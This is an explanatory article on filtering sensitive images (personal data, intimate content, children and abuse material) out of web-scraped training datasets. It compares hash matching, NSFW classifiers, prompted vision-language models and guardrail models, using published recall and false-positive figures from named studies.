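# Screening Datasets for Sensitive Images with Vision-Language Models

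## What must be kept out of a released image dataset, and how filters are scored

An image dataset is a collection of pictures, usually with captions, published so that other people can train or test AI models on it. The largest are built with software that gathers image links from billions of web pages, and people look at only a tiny fraction of the results. Some of those pictures should not be published, so curators, the people who assemble and release the datasets, first run automatic filters to find them.

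A newer kind of filter is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. The curator shows it one picture at a time and asks whether the picture is private, intimate or shows a child, and a program drops every image that gets a "Yes". Some curators consider a prompted VLM a workable filter on its own. Others would use layers of specialised detectors instead, and still others think people must check the images before publication. Choosing among these views requires knowing what the filter is supposed to catch and how to count its mistakes.

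### Three kinds of sensitive image

A sensitive image is one that a curator should not release because it is personal or intimate, or because it shows a child. These categories overlap, but a filter built for one can miss images in the others.

Personal images identify somebody or expose facts about them. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 collection of 12.8 billion image links with captions. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it and extracted text from the images with text-recognition software. They then ran a detector for names and identity numbers over the captions and extracted text, and checked the hits by hand because many were false alarms. They found credit card numbers, passport numbers and résumés, none of which a nudity detector is designed to catch. They estimate that at least 136,000 images in the full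 collection show people's résumés.

Intimate images show nudity, sexual activity or a comparably private situation. With adults, the problem is mostly consent. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research institute on online harms, told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that he had found many such images in a web-scraped dataset. He thought most of the people in them had probably never wanted the images distributed. The legality of publishing them varies by country.

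Child-related images show a real person under 18. *Neglected Risks* (Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) uses this United Nations definition of a child for its filter. Most of these images are innocent pictures of events such as birthdays, school plays and holidays. Releasing them raises concerns about privacy and later misuse, because the child did not agree to the release and a stranger may use the picture to trace or imitate the child. Some privacy laws give these pictures special treatment. Oregon's law, as Hong and colleagues describe it, counts any personal data of a known child under 13 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent, though it exempts much information that is already public.

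Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a small, separate part of the child-related images, and most countries forbid anyone to possess it. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), viewing or searching for it is also a federal crime in the United States, and most institutions may not look at a suspected image even to confirm what it is. A curator can test a filter on a thousand passport photos or holiday snaps of consenting families, but can neither assemble a test set of CSAM nor open a flagged image to check whether the flag was right. That work falls to a few bodies with legal permission, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which works under an agreement with public prosecutors. It is less settled how the law treats someone who unknowingly holds a thousand such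 images among several billion, though Thiel told Hendrix that the statutes are usually aimed at more intentional conduct.

### How the problem became visible

Most of what the public knows about sensitive images in training data comes from one dataset, LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe taking image links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with the alt-text that web authors attach to pictures for readers who cannot see them. They discarded pairs whose text and picture matched poorly and published the remaining 5.85 billion as a table of links and captions, without the pictures. Parts of the table were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The paper warned that harmful images were likely to get past the filters and recommended using the dataset only for academic research.

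Evidence of illegal content was anecdotal until Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched for it systematically. The search had to be done without anyone at Stanford opening the images. Thiel first took the entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be pornographic and submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian centre checked the matches. Thiel then used the numerical descriptions that come with the dataset to find the entries most similar to each confirmed image, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to scan. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn ranked the candidates that matched no known image, and the Canadian centre reviewed those ranked highest. Finally, Thiel compared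 exact fingerprints in the dataset's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

404 Media reported that the search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside parties validated 1,008. Those figures are minimums, because about 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead and the search began where the classifier's scores were highest. In the interview with Hendrix, Thiel said his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what the search had found.

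LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Its staff compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, as well as with Thiel's own list, and removed 2,236 matching links (LAION, 2024). LAION calls this number an upper bound and says that it refutes talk of many thousands. The figure is a sound upper bound on material that those organisations already had on record, and many of the links were probably dead. But a list of known images cannot put a bound on the number of unknown ones, so the figure does not rule out Thiel's higher guess.

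If LAION had removed only those 2,236 links, anyone could have compared the old and new tables to obtain a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore removed many harmless links as well. One version of Re-LAION drops about 65 million entries that combine a very high pornography score with suspicious words in the caption. A stricter version drops about 176 million, roughly 3% of the original. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103.8 million images, includes pictures from LAION's English portion only if they also appear in the stricter release.

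LAION-5B also contained ordinary family pictures. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported in June 2024 that it had found 170 identifiable photos of Brazilian children in the dataset, and Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) added 190 from Australia a month later. In each case the organisation had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries. It does not describe those entries as a random sample, so the finds can't be scaled up to estimate a total, but the dataset very likely contained more such photos. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) later counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children.

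The photos show births, preschool music, children in underwear at home and girls in swimsuits at a school carnival. One photo shows two small boys in front of a mural, and its caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. A stranger would learn little about the boys from the picture alone but could trace them with the caption. LAION confirmed the findings and removed the links, but maintained that children and their guardians were responsible for taking such pictures off the internet. LAION also says it checked the 399 links it received from Human Rights Watch and found that only some led to private information.

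### What the earlier filters cannot see

*LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes the filters LAION used for an earlier and smaller collection, and LAION still points to that account when it explains how it screened for CSAM. The filters relied on CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI that converts a picture or a piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which for embeddings u and v is u·v divided by the product of their lengths. LAION's software compared each picture with category words such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn". It tagged the picture NSFW ("not safe for work") if the two closest words were both sexual, and "unsure" if only one was. It then searched the captions in those two groups for words to do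 with children or teenagers and dropped any sample that had one. In a further step, LAION looked for signs of children in the picture itself, again by comparing it with category words.

The caption search therefore applied only to pictures that already looked sexual. By design, a picture of a clothed child passed the filter even if its caption included a full name.

A more basic weakness of caption keywords is that they filter on the text, not the picture. Alt-text is often advertising copy or a string of search terms. As Thiel remarked to Hendrix, people who post abuse images do not label them "underaged". Image models also don't handle that word well, since it names a legal status.

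Hash matching compares an image's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies, whereas a perceptual hash such as PhotoDNA's tolerates small alterations. A major advantage of both is that nobody has to look at the images, and child-safety bodies still recommend them for CSAM. Neither can find an image that isn't on the list, so both miss new abuse images, family photos and passports.

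NSFW classifiers score the picture itself, and the curator picks the score above which an image counts as flagged. LAION-5B's first classifier was trained on about 682,000 examples in five classes (neutral, drawing, porn, hentai and "sexy"). In a hand-checked test by Schuhmann and colleagues, it flagged 96.45% of the sexual images and 7.96% of the others. They later replaced it with a simpler model built on CLIP. Such a classifier only sorts images into its classes, so a passport or a clothed toddler counts as neutral. Flagging an image also doesn't remove it from the dataset. According to LAION, the overwhelming majority of the CSAM matches had scores above 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier had identified them as sexual, but they stayed in the dataset because LAION's policy was to tag sexual images and let users decide.

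The datasets used to train nudity detectors can also contain abusive images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 known or suspected abusive images of minors in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build these detectors.

### How a VLM answers a question about a picture

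Unlike CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a given phrase, a VLM generates the phrase itself. Caetano and colleagues used LLaVA, an open VLM first released in 2023. It joins an existing vision encoder, often CLIP's, to an existing language decoder, the type of model behind text chatbots. The encoder divides the picture into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each. A small connecting network converts these lists into the format the decoder uses for words. The decoder receives the converted picture followed by the question. It then calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The answer tends to be relevant because the model was trained on many pictures paired with instructions and suitable replies.

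"Yes" is therefore the continuation to which the model assigned the highest probability, given this picture and wording. LLaVA has no separate component for detecting children.

VLMs appealed to curators because the prompt, rather than the training data, defined what counted as a sensitive image. When Caetano and colleagues asked LLaVA whether there were any children in a picture, it replied with a full sentence about a baby or a toddler, which a program cannot easily sort. They added an instruction to reply with only "Yes" or "No" and got a one-word answer, which a program can use to keep or remove the image. They added another sentence telling the model to disregard cartoons. To make a similar change to an NSFW classifier, LAION would have had to gather and label new examples and train it again. With a VLM, the curator only edits the prompt and can use the same model to look for either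 passports or children.

### Counting the mistakes

A filter that is easy to write can still miss sensitive images or flag images that are not sensitive. If a dataset of 100 images contains 10 sensitive ones and the filter flags 17, at least 7 of the flagged images are not sensitive.

| | Flagged (removed) | Passed (kept) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
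| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

*Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of sensitive images that the filter flags: 8 of 10, or 80%. The 2 that it lets through are *false negatives*, and a release publishes them. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless images that it flags, 9 of 90, or 10%; the removal of those 9 is *over-blocking*. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that are sensitive, 8 of 17, or 47%. *Prevalence* is the share of all images that are sensitive, in this case 10%. The four are connected:

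precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

It follows that a precision figure from one dataset does not carry over to another in which sensitive images are rarer.

Plain accuracy, the share of all images that the filter sorts correctly, is 89% in the table but is a poor guide. Schuhmann reports that in an early LAION check, annotators compared their own judgement of 3,456 samples from the 2021 collection with the automatic NSFW tags. The tags correctly identified 4 sexual images and 3,371 harmless ones, missed 8 sexual images and wrongly flagged 73 harmless ones. Their accuracy was 97.7%, but their recall was only 33% (4 of 12) and their precision about 5%. Because only 12 of the samples were sexual, a filter that flagged nothing would have been 99.7% accurate.

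Twelve sensitive images are too few to estimate recall precisely (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 65%). The post still concluded that the tagging errors didn't matter because sexual images were rare, at under 1%. In a collection of 413 million images, 8 misses in 3,456 correspond to nearly a million wrongly tagged images.

These measures also depend on what the tester counted as sensitive. If a filter passes a photo of a child taken from behind, that is a miss under one definition and correct under another. A filter's recall for nudity is also no evidence of its recall for identity documents. Even a filter with high recall can miss many images in a large dataset. DataComp CommonPool came with software that blurs faces, and its curators measured the recall of the underlying face detector at 90.53%. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of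 real human faces.

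## The view that one prompted question per image is a workable filter

The simplest way to screen a dataset with a VLM is to ask one question about each picture and act on the answer. Caetano and colleagues built such a filter in 2025, and their results are the best argument for it. Thiel had searched LAION-5B for abuse, but they wanted to remove every picture of an identifiable child, even at a birthday party, because the families had never agreed to the release.

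The filter is meant to discourage people from gathering pictures of children, but training a conventional child detector requires gathering and labeling thousands of them. A curator who prompts an existing model avoids this and needs little more than a short script. Caetano and colleagues admit that this only partly solves the problem, since the models they used were trained on collections that include children.

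### The pipeline and its four prompts

The model gets one question per picture and no caption, and a program removes every picture for which the model answers "Yes". A curator could instead ask several questions in a row, such as whether there is a child, whether the child is real and whether the face is visible. Caetano and colleagues decided against this because each extra question means another run of the model, so they put every condition into a single prompt, which they extended in steps.

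Caetano and colleagues started with the question "Are there any children in the picture?" They first added an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No", then an exclusion for cartoons. The fourth version of the prompt also excludes "children facing away or with the face not visible". They reasoned that such pictures carry little risk of tracking or profiling, so there was little reason to remove them from the dataset.

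That last exclusion is debatable. It is reasonable for a picture on its own, but curators usually publish pictures with captions, and some captions in LAION-5B included children's full names. If a photo shows a girl from behind and its caption includes her name and school, the correct answer to the fourth prompt is "No", and the photo stays in the dataset. Searching the captions for names would catch some of these cases, but the filter would then no longer be one question per image.

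### The test on Instagram pictures

Caetano and colleagues tested the filter on #PraCegoVer (roughly "for the blind to see"), a collection of public Instagram posts with captions and descriptions in Portuguese. They used keywords such as "family", "beach" and "university" to select 4,500 posts, then picked out 701 pictures of identifiable children and 663 pictures without any. The captions and descriptions helped them judge ages, because a caption about a son's first day at school can settle whether someone is a child when the face is ambiguous. They chose some of the 663 to confuse the models, with scenes and objects that resemble those in the pictures of children.

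They then ran eight versions of LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6, which date from 2023 and early 2024. Six use the language decoder Vicuna, one uses Mistral, and the largest uses Hermes-Yi. "LoRA" marks versions tuned by training only a small set of added weights to save computing resources, and "7B" means seven billion parameters. Each model ran in three response modes, whose results mostly differed by less than two percentage points. The table gives the results for the "detailed description" mode as recall / false positive rate in percent.

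| Model | "Yes" or "No" only | Real children only | Identifiable children only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 98.0 / 22.6 | 97.3 / 19.9 | 98.6 / 30.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B LoRA | 97.0 / 19.3 | 96.3 / 15.4 | 97.0 / 18.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 98.4 / 20.8 | 98.9 / 22.3 | 98.7 / 22.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B LoRA | 98.3 / 22.0 | 97.3 / 16.9 | 97.6 / 14.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B | 98.3 / 17.6 | 98.3 / 18.9 | 99.0 / 24.4 |
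| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 13B | 98.6 / 19.0 | 96.4 / 12.7 | 96.0 / 13.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 86.6 / 6.5 | 39.8 / 44.8 | 16.5 / 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 98.0 / 17.6 | 97.9 / 33.6 | 95.4 / 54.8 |

With the plain Yes/No question, seven of the eight models found at least 97% of the child pictures. The best recall, 99.0%, came from LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B with the longest prompt. It missed 7 of the 701 child pictures and wrongly flagged about 162 of the 663 others, a false positive rate of 24.4%.

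Caetano and colleagues chose this combination because they put recall first. Missing a sensitive picture is the worse mistake, because strangers can copy it once it is published, while a wrongly removed picture is only one lost example. But recall can't be the only criterion, since a program that flags everything has a recall of 100%. With the same prompt, LLaVA-1.5 13B LoRA missed 17 child pictures and wrongly flagged about 97 others. The chosen combination caught 10 more child pictures but wrongly flagged 65 more harmless ones. Many curators would accept that. In a dataset where only one picture in a hundred shows a child, though, the same rates would mean losing about 680 harmless pictures for each additional child picture caught.

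The 99.0% is also a little flattering. It is the best of 72 combinations of model, mode and prompt, measured on the same pictures that the researchers had used to develop the final prompt. With 701 child pictures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 98.0% to 99.5%, so several of the runners-up may be just as good. (A larger hand-labelled set has since appeared in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025), with 1,675 child images.)

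The longer prompts had a more troubling effect. Each added condition narrows the definition, so a model that applied them correctly would flag fewer pictures each time. LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 13B roughly did so, and its false positive rate fell from 19.0% to 13.7%. The winning model's rate rose from 17.6% to 24.4%. With the longest prompt, it flagged about 5 more child pictures and about 45 more harmless ones than with the plain question, so its recall improved because it answered "Yes" more often overall. Caetano and colleagues had added the last condition to keep more useful data, but with this model the filter would keep less.

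The Mistral-based model's recall fell from about 87% to about 40% and then to about 15%, while its false positive rate rose from under 8% to about 62%. By the end it flagged pictures without children roughly four times as often as pictures with them. Swapping its "Yes" and "No" answers would have produced a far better filter, with a recall of about 85%. The model was therefore still separating the two kinds of picture but reversing the labels, possibly because the prompt stacks exclusions.

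A curator who had copied the winning prompt and run it on this model without a test would have published about 85% of the child pictures. One prompted question per image is therefore a workable filter only if the curator first tests that prompt on that model with labelled pictures. The test takes hundreds of pictures of children rather than thousands, but someone still has to gather them, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

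### The run on the full collection

After the test, Caetano and colleagues applied the winning model and prompt to all of #PraCegoVer. They had already removed near-duplicates and posts whose text didn't fit the picture, which left 272,245 images. The filter flagged 41,900 of them, or 15.4%.

They do not report how many of those flags were right, so the precision is unknown. The total is still encouraging for their method. At a false positive rate of 24.4%, as in the test, the filter would have flagged about 66,000 pictures even in a collection with no children, which is more than it actually flagged. The false positive rate on the full collection must therefore have been below 15.4%, and probably well below, because many Instagram pictures show real children. The 663 harmless pictures in the test were evidently harder than ordinary ones.

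The run also used little energy. The winning model needed 11.7 kilowatt-hours per 100,000 images, or about 32 for the whole collection. At the same rate, the 5.85 billion entries of LAION-5B would take about 680 megawatt-hours, which a large laboratory can afford but a volunteer project probably can't. Caetano and colleagues also tried a lighter tool, a 2018 model that finds faces and estimates their ages. It used about one eighteenth of the energy but reached a recall of only 85.8%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless images passed, was 77.3%, which implies a false positive rate of about 31%. In this preliminary comparison, the general model with a typed question did better than the purpose-built one on both measures.

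### The test on Open Images

The filter did worse on a second, much larger test. Open Images V7 is a collection of Flickr photographs in which annotators have drawn boxes around people and labelled them "boy", "girl", "man" or "woman". Caetano and colleagues took 50,000 pictures with a boy or girl and 50,000 with a man or woman but no child label. The winning model and prompt had a recall of 71.7% and a false positive rate of 16.2%, so the filter missed about 14,150 pictures that had a child label and flagged about 8,100 that had none.

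Caetano and colleagues blame much of this on the labels. They reviewed all the errors and found children labeled "man" or "woman", children with no label, adult women labeled "girl", and people labeled as both a child and an adult.

This is a good reply for the false positives. The annotators of Open Images only confirmed or rejected labels that software had suggested, so if the software never suggested "boy", a boy in the picture stayed unlabelled. Some of the 8,100 flags were therefore correct, but the filter also tended to flag crowded scenes with no children in them.

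The reply explains the misses less well. Caetano and colleagues inspected every error but don't report how many labels were wrong. For the true recall to be 90%, about 10,200 of the 14,150 misses, or 72%, would have to be pictures without a child. For it to match the 99.0% of the first test, 97% of the misses would have to be. Even if all 8,100 supposed false positives showed children, recall would rise only to about 76%.

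Some of the misses are clearly the filter's errors. Caetano and colleagues name teenagers as a common cause, and a sixteen-year-old is a child under the United Nations definition they adopt. As they point out, people also find teenagers hard to tell from adults. This is a reason to expect the same misses from newer and stronger models. In the Instagram test, the researchers could use captions to determine a teenager's age, but the filter isn't given the captions.

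A mismatch between the prompt and the labels may account for more of the misses than labelling errors do. The prompt excludes children whose faces are hidden, but a boy seen from behind can still have the label "boy" in Open Images, so a correct "No" counts as a miss. The Instagram test avoided this problem because all 701 of its pictures showed identifiable children.

The recall on ordinary photographs is thus probably between 72% and 99%, a wide range for a release decision. If all 41,900 flagged pictures in #PraCegoVer really show children, the filter left about 420 other pictures of children in the collection at a recall of 99.0%, and about 16,500 at 71.7%. Relabelling a few hundred randomly chosen Open Images misses would have narrowed the range considerably.

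Caetano and colleagues support a more cautious version of this view. They write that the method does not guarantee complete removal, and that nobody should treat a filtered dataset as free of children. They did not check whether the filter misses more children of one ethnicity or gender. They also warn that someone could collect pictures of children, with hardly any programming, by keeping the ones the filter flags. They present the paper as a call to take the problem seriously, and expressly do not advocate using these models systematically for this task. Their filter is workable in that it removes most of the pictures it targets, but a "No" from it is weak evidence that any one picture is safe.

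### Prompts in the dataset papers of 2026

Later papers use the same method with longer prompts and broader aims. In *Unsafe2Safe*, Dinh and Jin (2026) describe a pipeline that finds private images and alters them with an image generator. To find the images, they ask InternVL2.5, an open VLM from 2024, to set a privacy flag to TRUE or FALSE without explanation. The prompt lists nine kinds of private content, condensed from the 67 attributes in VISPR, a 2017 research dataset with privacy labels. The list covers faces and tattoos, wheelchairs and medicines, receipts and number plates, uniforms, family gatherings, bedrooms and clocks. The model must answer TRUE if it is unsure. The prompt also names some doubtful cases that always count as private, such as a blurred name tag or a group of people without visible faces.

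On the VISPR test pictures, this prompt had a recall of 97.5% and a precision of 79.3%. Dinh and Jin conclude that the filter misses only a negligible fraction of the sensitive images. Recall was lower when they asked narrower questions, at 85.0% for faces, 89.2% for signs of ill health, 82.9% for vehicles and number plates, and 77.8% for personal or political opinions.

The broad question does better because a private picture usually contains several private things, and the filter needs to detect only one. If it missed 15% of faces and 17% of number plates independently, it would miss both in under 3% of the pictures that contain both. Real misses are not independent, since a dark photo can hide everything in it, but having several private things in a picture still makes it more likely that the filter will detect one. The 97.5% figure therefore should not reassure a curator whose pictures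 each contain just one sensitive detail.

The broad question also flags many pictures. In MIT Indoor67, a dataset of indoor scenes, only 1,605 of 3,991 training pictures passed. Dinh and Jin alter the flagged pictures rather than recommend dropping them, and they let the tool's users decide what counts as private.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, wrote a prompt with the opposite bias. Their benchmark, MPS-Bench, tests whether a VLM's advice is safe for the particular person who asks. To get realistic images, they collected candidates from Reddit and existing research datasets and passed them through three VLM filters, the first for privacy. After filtering and selection, the benchmark contains 584 images.

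Their privacy prompt defines a violation as a picture that clearly shows the uncensored, identifiable face of a private individual. The model should allow public figures it can recognise, faces that are blurred, masked or too small, news photos, screenshots, security-camera footage, anything that looks widely shared, and memes, even if the face is recognisable. When in doubt, it should "default to allowing the image". The model must reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, giving a short reason followed by a "keep" value of true or false.

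| | What the prompt targets | If the model is unsure | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caetano and colleagues | Real children with visible faces | No instruction | "Yes" or "No" |
| Dinh and Jin | Nine kinds of private content | Flag | TRUE or FALSE, no explanation |
| Sun and colleagues | Identifiable faces of private people | Keep | JSON with a reason and a verdict |

Unlike a one-word answer, the JSON format lets a curator read the reasons and see, for example, that the model keeps passing images of strangers because it misidentifies them as celebrities. A VLM also produces its answer word by word, so a reason given first can influence the verdict that follows. Sun and colleagues publish no error rate for the filter, so it is unclear whether this makes the verdicts more accurate.

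Publishing the prompt lets outsiders check the rule. Sun and colleagues write that their filter removes pictures with identifiable private individuals "or sensitive personal information", but the prompt covers only faces. A legible bank statement on a kitchen table would pass, and one of their sources is a dataset of financial documents. The exception for security footage is also odd, since people filmed by a shop's camera are mostly private individuals who never chose to be filmed. A curator could correct both faults in a minute. They would be much harder to find in a trained classifier, because its rule exists only as numerical weights.

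Dinh and Jin's prompt would remove nearly every picture of a person, while Sun and colleagues' prompt would keep many of them. A curator could truthfully describe either resulting dataset as "screened for private images with a VLM", so that description means little without the prompt, the model's name and a measured recall.

None of the three prompts is designed for intimate images. The closest is Dinh and Jin's list, which mentions "visible skin in private contexts". A curator who wants to screen for nudity or sexual activity has to decide many borderline cases in advance. For example, *SafeVision* (2025) describes a guardrail model, which is a VLM further trained to judge images against a written safety policy, and defines that policy's "Sexy" category with more than a dozen entries. These include kissing without nudity, very small bikinis and naked bathers in clear water, while pictures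 with visible genitals belong in a separate "Adult" category. A short question such as whether an image is likely to contain private information, which *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) uses, leaves all of these decisions to the model.

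## The view that specialised detectors should do the work in layers

A general VLM can recognise a child, a naked body or a passport, but nobody trained it to filter such images out of a dataset. A curator who uses it as a filter has to accept whatever error rates result, and rewording the prompt can make them much worse, as it did for the LLaVA model that reversed its labels. Supporters of the second view prefer tools built for the job: fingerprint lists for known illegal images, trained classifiers for new ones, and other detectors for nudity, faces or documents. They layer these tools so that one can catch what another misses.

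OpenAI has conceded part of this case about its own gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify whether a piece of text breaks a written policy supplied with it. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled samples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy, and small classifiers can screen the material first. OpenAI made the comparison on text, so it supports the view for images only by analogy. The advantage also depends on someone gathering and labelling the training samples.

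A trained classifier also returns a score instead of a bare "Yes". The curator can calibrate the scores so that about 80% of the images that score 0.8 really are sensitive, and likewise for other values. The curator can then estimate how many flags will be wrong at each threshold, and choose a low threshold for a public release or a high one where keeping data matters more.

### Known and new abuse images

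Layering is most developed for CSAM, where hash matching usually comes first. Hash matching requires software that computes image fingerprints and a list to compare them with. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends PhotoDNA or Meta's PDQ for the software, and lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) or the Internet Watch Foundation. It warns that not every supplier provides both software and a list.

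PDQ turns each picture into a string of 256 bits. The software counts how many bits differ between that string and each one on the list, and reports a match if few enough differ. Resizing or compressing a picture changes only a few bits, so the copy still matches. A higher limit catches more heavily altered copies but also produces more chance matches, and even a tiny rate of chance matches adds up over billions of pictures.

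Getting access to matching tools is harder than running them. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, sublicenses PhotoDNA to eligible companies, and the Internet Watch Foundation has a matching service for eligible small businesses and startups. A university group that releases one dataset may not fit either category. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes the documentation as scarce and the process for getting access as opaque. ROOST has an interest in making this criticism because it builds free software for safety teams, but it also deals with organisations that struggle to get access.

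New images need a classifier. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, count fewer than five on the market and distinguish two ways of building them. Some developers train a model on confirmed CSAM held by a body such as NCMEC. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator so that they don't have to handle abuse images. These proxy systems miss abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. They also have lower recall because both parts must be right about an image to detect it. If each part is right about 90% of abuse images and their errors are independent, the pair detects 81%. Buyers often can't find out which kind a vendor is selling.

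Even the proxy route has a legal risk. Anyone who downloaded the NudeNet collection to train a nudity detector also downloaded the known or suspected abuse images in it. Using the finished NudeNet detector avoids the download, but in a comparison by *SafeVision* it scored only 43.8% on a set of NSFW images, compared with 85.2% for LAION's detector and 88.3% for a commercial Microsoft service. Another detector also scored 43.8%, so the figure may partly reflect how the testers matched the detectors' classes to their own.

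General moderation tools cannot replace specialised detectors. OpenAI's free Moderation API checks text and images for harmful content, but its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. OpenAI tells developers that the API is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. For uploads to its own products, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes two layers: hash matching for known CSAM and a classifier from Thorn for possible new material.

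### Guardrail models

Most other kinds of sensitive images have no comparable lists or ready-made classifiers, and training a separate classifier for each kind is slow. A guardrail model is a compromise between the first two views because the curator still writes the rule in words, but the model has had extra training for the job.

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes a specialised detector in detail. The model receives a picture and a written policy. The default policy has nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and lists what a picture should not show and what it may show in each. Nudity in a medical textbook, for example, can be acceptable. The model replies in JSON with a rating of "Safe" or "Unsafe", then the best-fitting category, and finally a reason. Because the rating comes before the reason, the reason can't influence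 it, unlike in Sun and colleagues' format.

The training data came from an existing collection of morally charged photographs, to which Helff and colleagues added images from Google and Bing until every category had at least 100. People assigned the ratings and categories. A model then wrote the reasons, with the human labels in its prompt so that the reasons would support the right verdict. The finished set has 5,466 samples, 824 of them reserved for testing.

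The researchers altered the policy in some samples so that the model would read it rather than memorise which pictures are bad. In some of these, they permitted the category of an unsafe picture and changed the correct answer to "Safe". In others, they permitted up to three categories unrelated to the violation, and the answer stayed "Unsafe". Without this second group, a model could have learned that any exemption in the policy means "Safe".

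They measure this flexibility with the policy exception rate (PER), the share of samples with a permitted violation that the model gets right, and combine it with balanced accuracy:

policy exception score = (2 × PER × balanced accuracy) / (PER + balanced accuracy)

A model with a balanced accuracy of 90% that rarely applies exemptions, and so has a PER of 10%, scores only 18%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average. The formula gives a low score to a model that sorts pictures well but doesn't adjust to a changed rule. Helff and colleagues saw this fault in the plain LLaVA model they started from, which described the pictures correctly but made little use of the policy.

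However, these exceptions only loosen the policy. A curator who wants to remove family photos or passports has to tighten it, because none of the nine default categories covers them. A model can learn to ignore a category it was trained on without being able to apply a new one.

*SafeVision* tried to solve that problem. Its developers started from InternVL2.5 and wrote six different question-and-answer pairs for each training picture instead of one, arguing that a model trained on a single kind of question loses its general understanding of images. They trained the model in rounds. After each round, GPT-4o examined the mistakes and added missing cases to the policy, and a group of VLMs removed doubtful pictures from the data.

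In a further stage, the developers gave the verdict more weight than the rest of the answer. A language model normally learns equally from every token, which is a word or piece of a word. If 2 of an answer's 40 tokens give the verdict, they make up 5% of the training signal. Counting each of them ten times raises that share to 34%. Accuracy improved as the developers raised the weight, then fell when the model began to learn too little from the rest of the answer. The finished model can reply with a label alone or add an explanation.

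*SafeVision* reports these results, with accuracy in percent:

| Model | VisionHarm-T | VisionHarm-C | UnsafeBench | LlavaGuard's data | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVision 8B | 92.0 | 91.3 | 71.4 | 79.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.4 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 5.0 |
| LlavaGuard 34B | 72.7 | 54.5 | 61.6 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| InternVL2.5 26B | 53.4 | 75.1 | 64.3 | 46.7 | 4.8 |

SafeVision leads on all four test sets, but its developers built the first two. On UnsafeBench, which they did not build, its lead over GPT-4o shrinks to about one percentage point. The lead is larger on LlavaGuard's data, whose categories closely resemble those SafeVision trained on. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the table is weak evidence of how a guardrail model compares with the general models of late 2026. GPT-4o beat LlavaGuard on three of the four sets, so extra safety training does not reliably make a model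 better than a prompted general model.

The speed advantage is more convincing. At 0.3 seconds per image, a single processor would take about a year to screen 100 million images. At 5 seconds per image, GPT-4o would take almost 16 years if the calls ran one after another, although a curator with enough money could run many at once. The smallest LlavaGuard model, with half a billion parameters, takes 0.075 seconds per image, or about three months for the same collection.

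The results on unfamiliar categories are the most useful for a curator with an unusual policy. On a set of pictures of hanging and another of weapons, the 34B LlavaGuard scored zero on both, while GPT-4o scored 71.7% and 82.8%. *SafeVision* attributes the zeros to categories that LlavaGuard had not seen in training. That can't be the whole explanation, since LlavaGuard's default policy includes both self-harm and weapons. A different category name or prompt layout may have been enough to make it fail, which would be just as bad for a curator who rewrites the policy.

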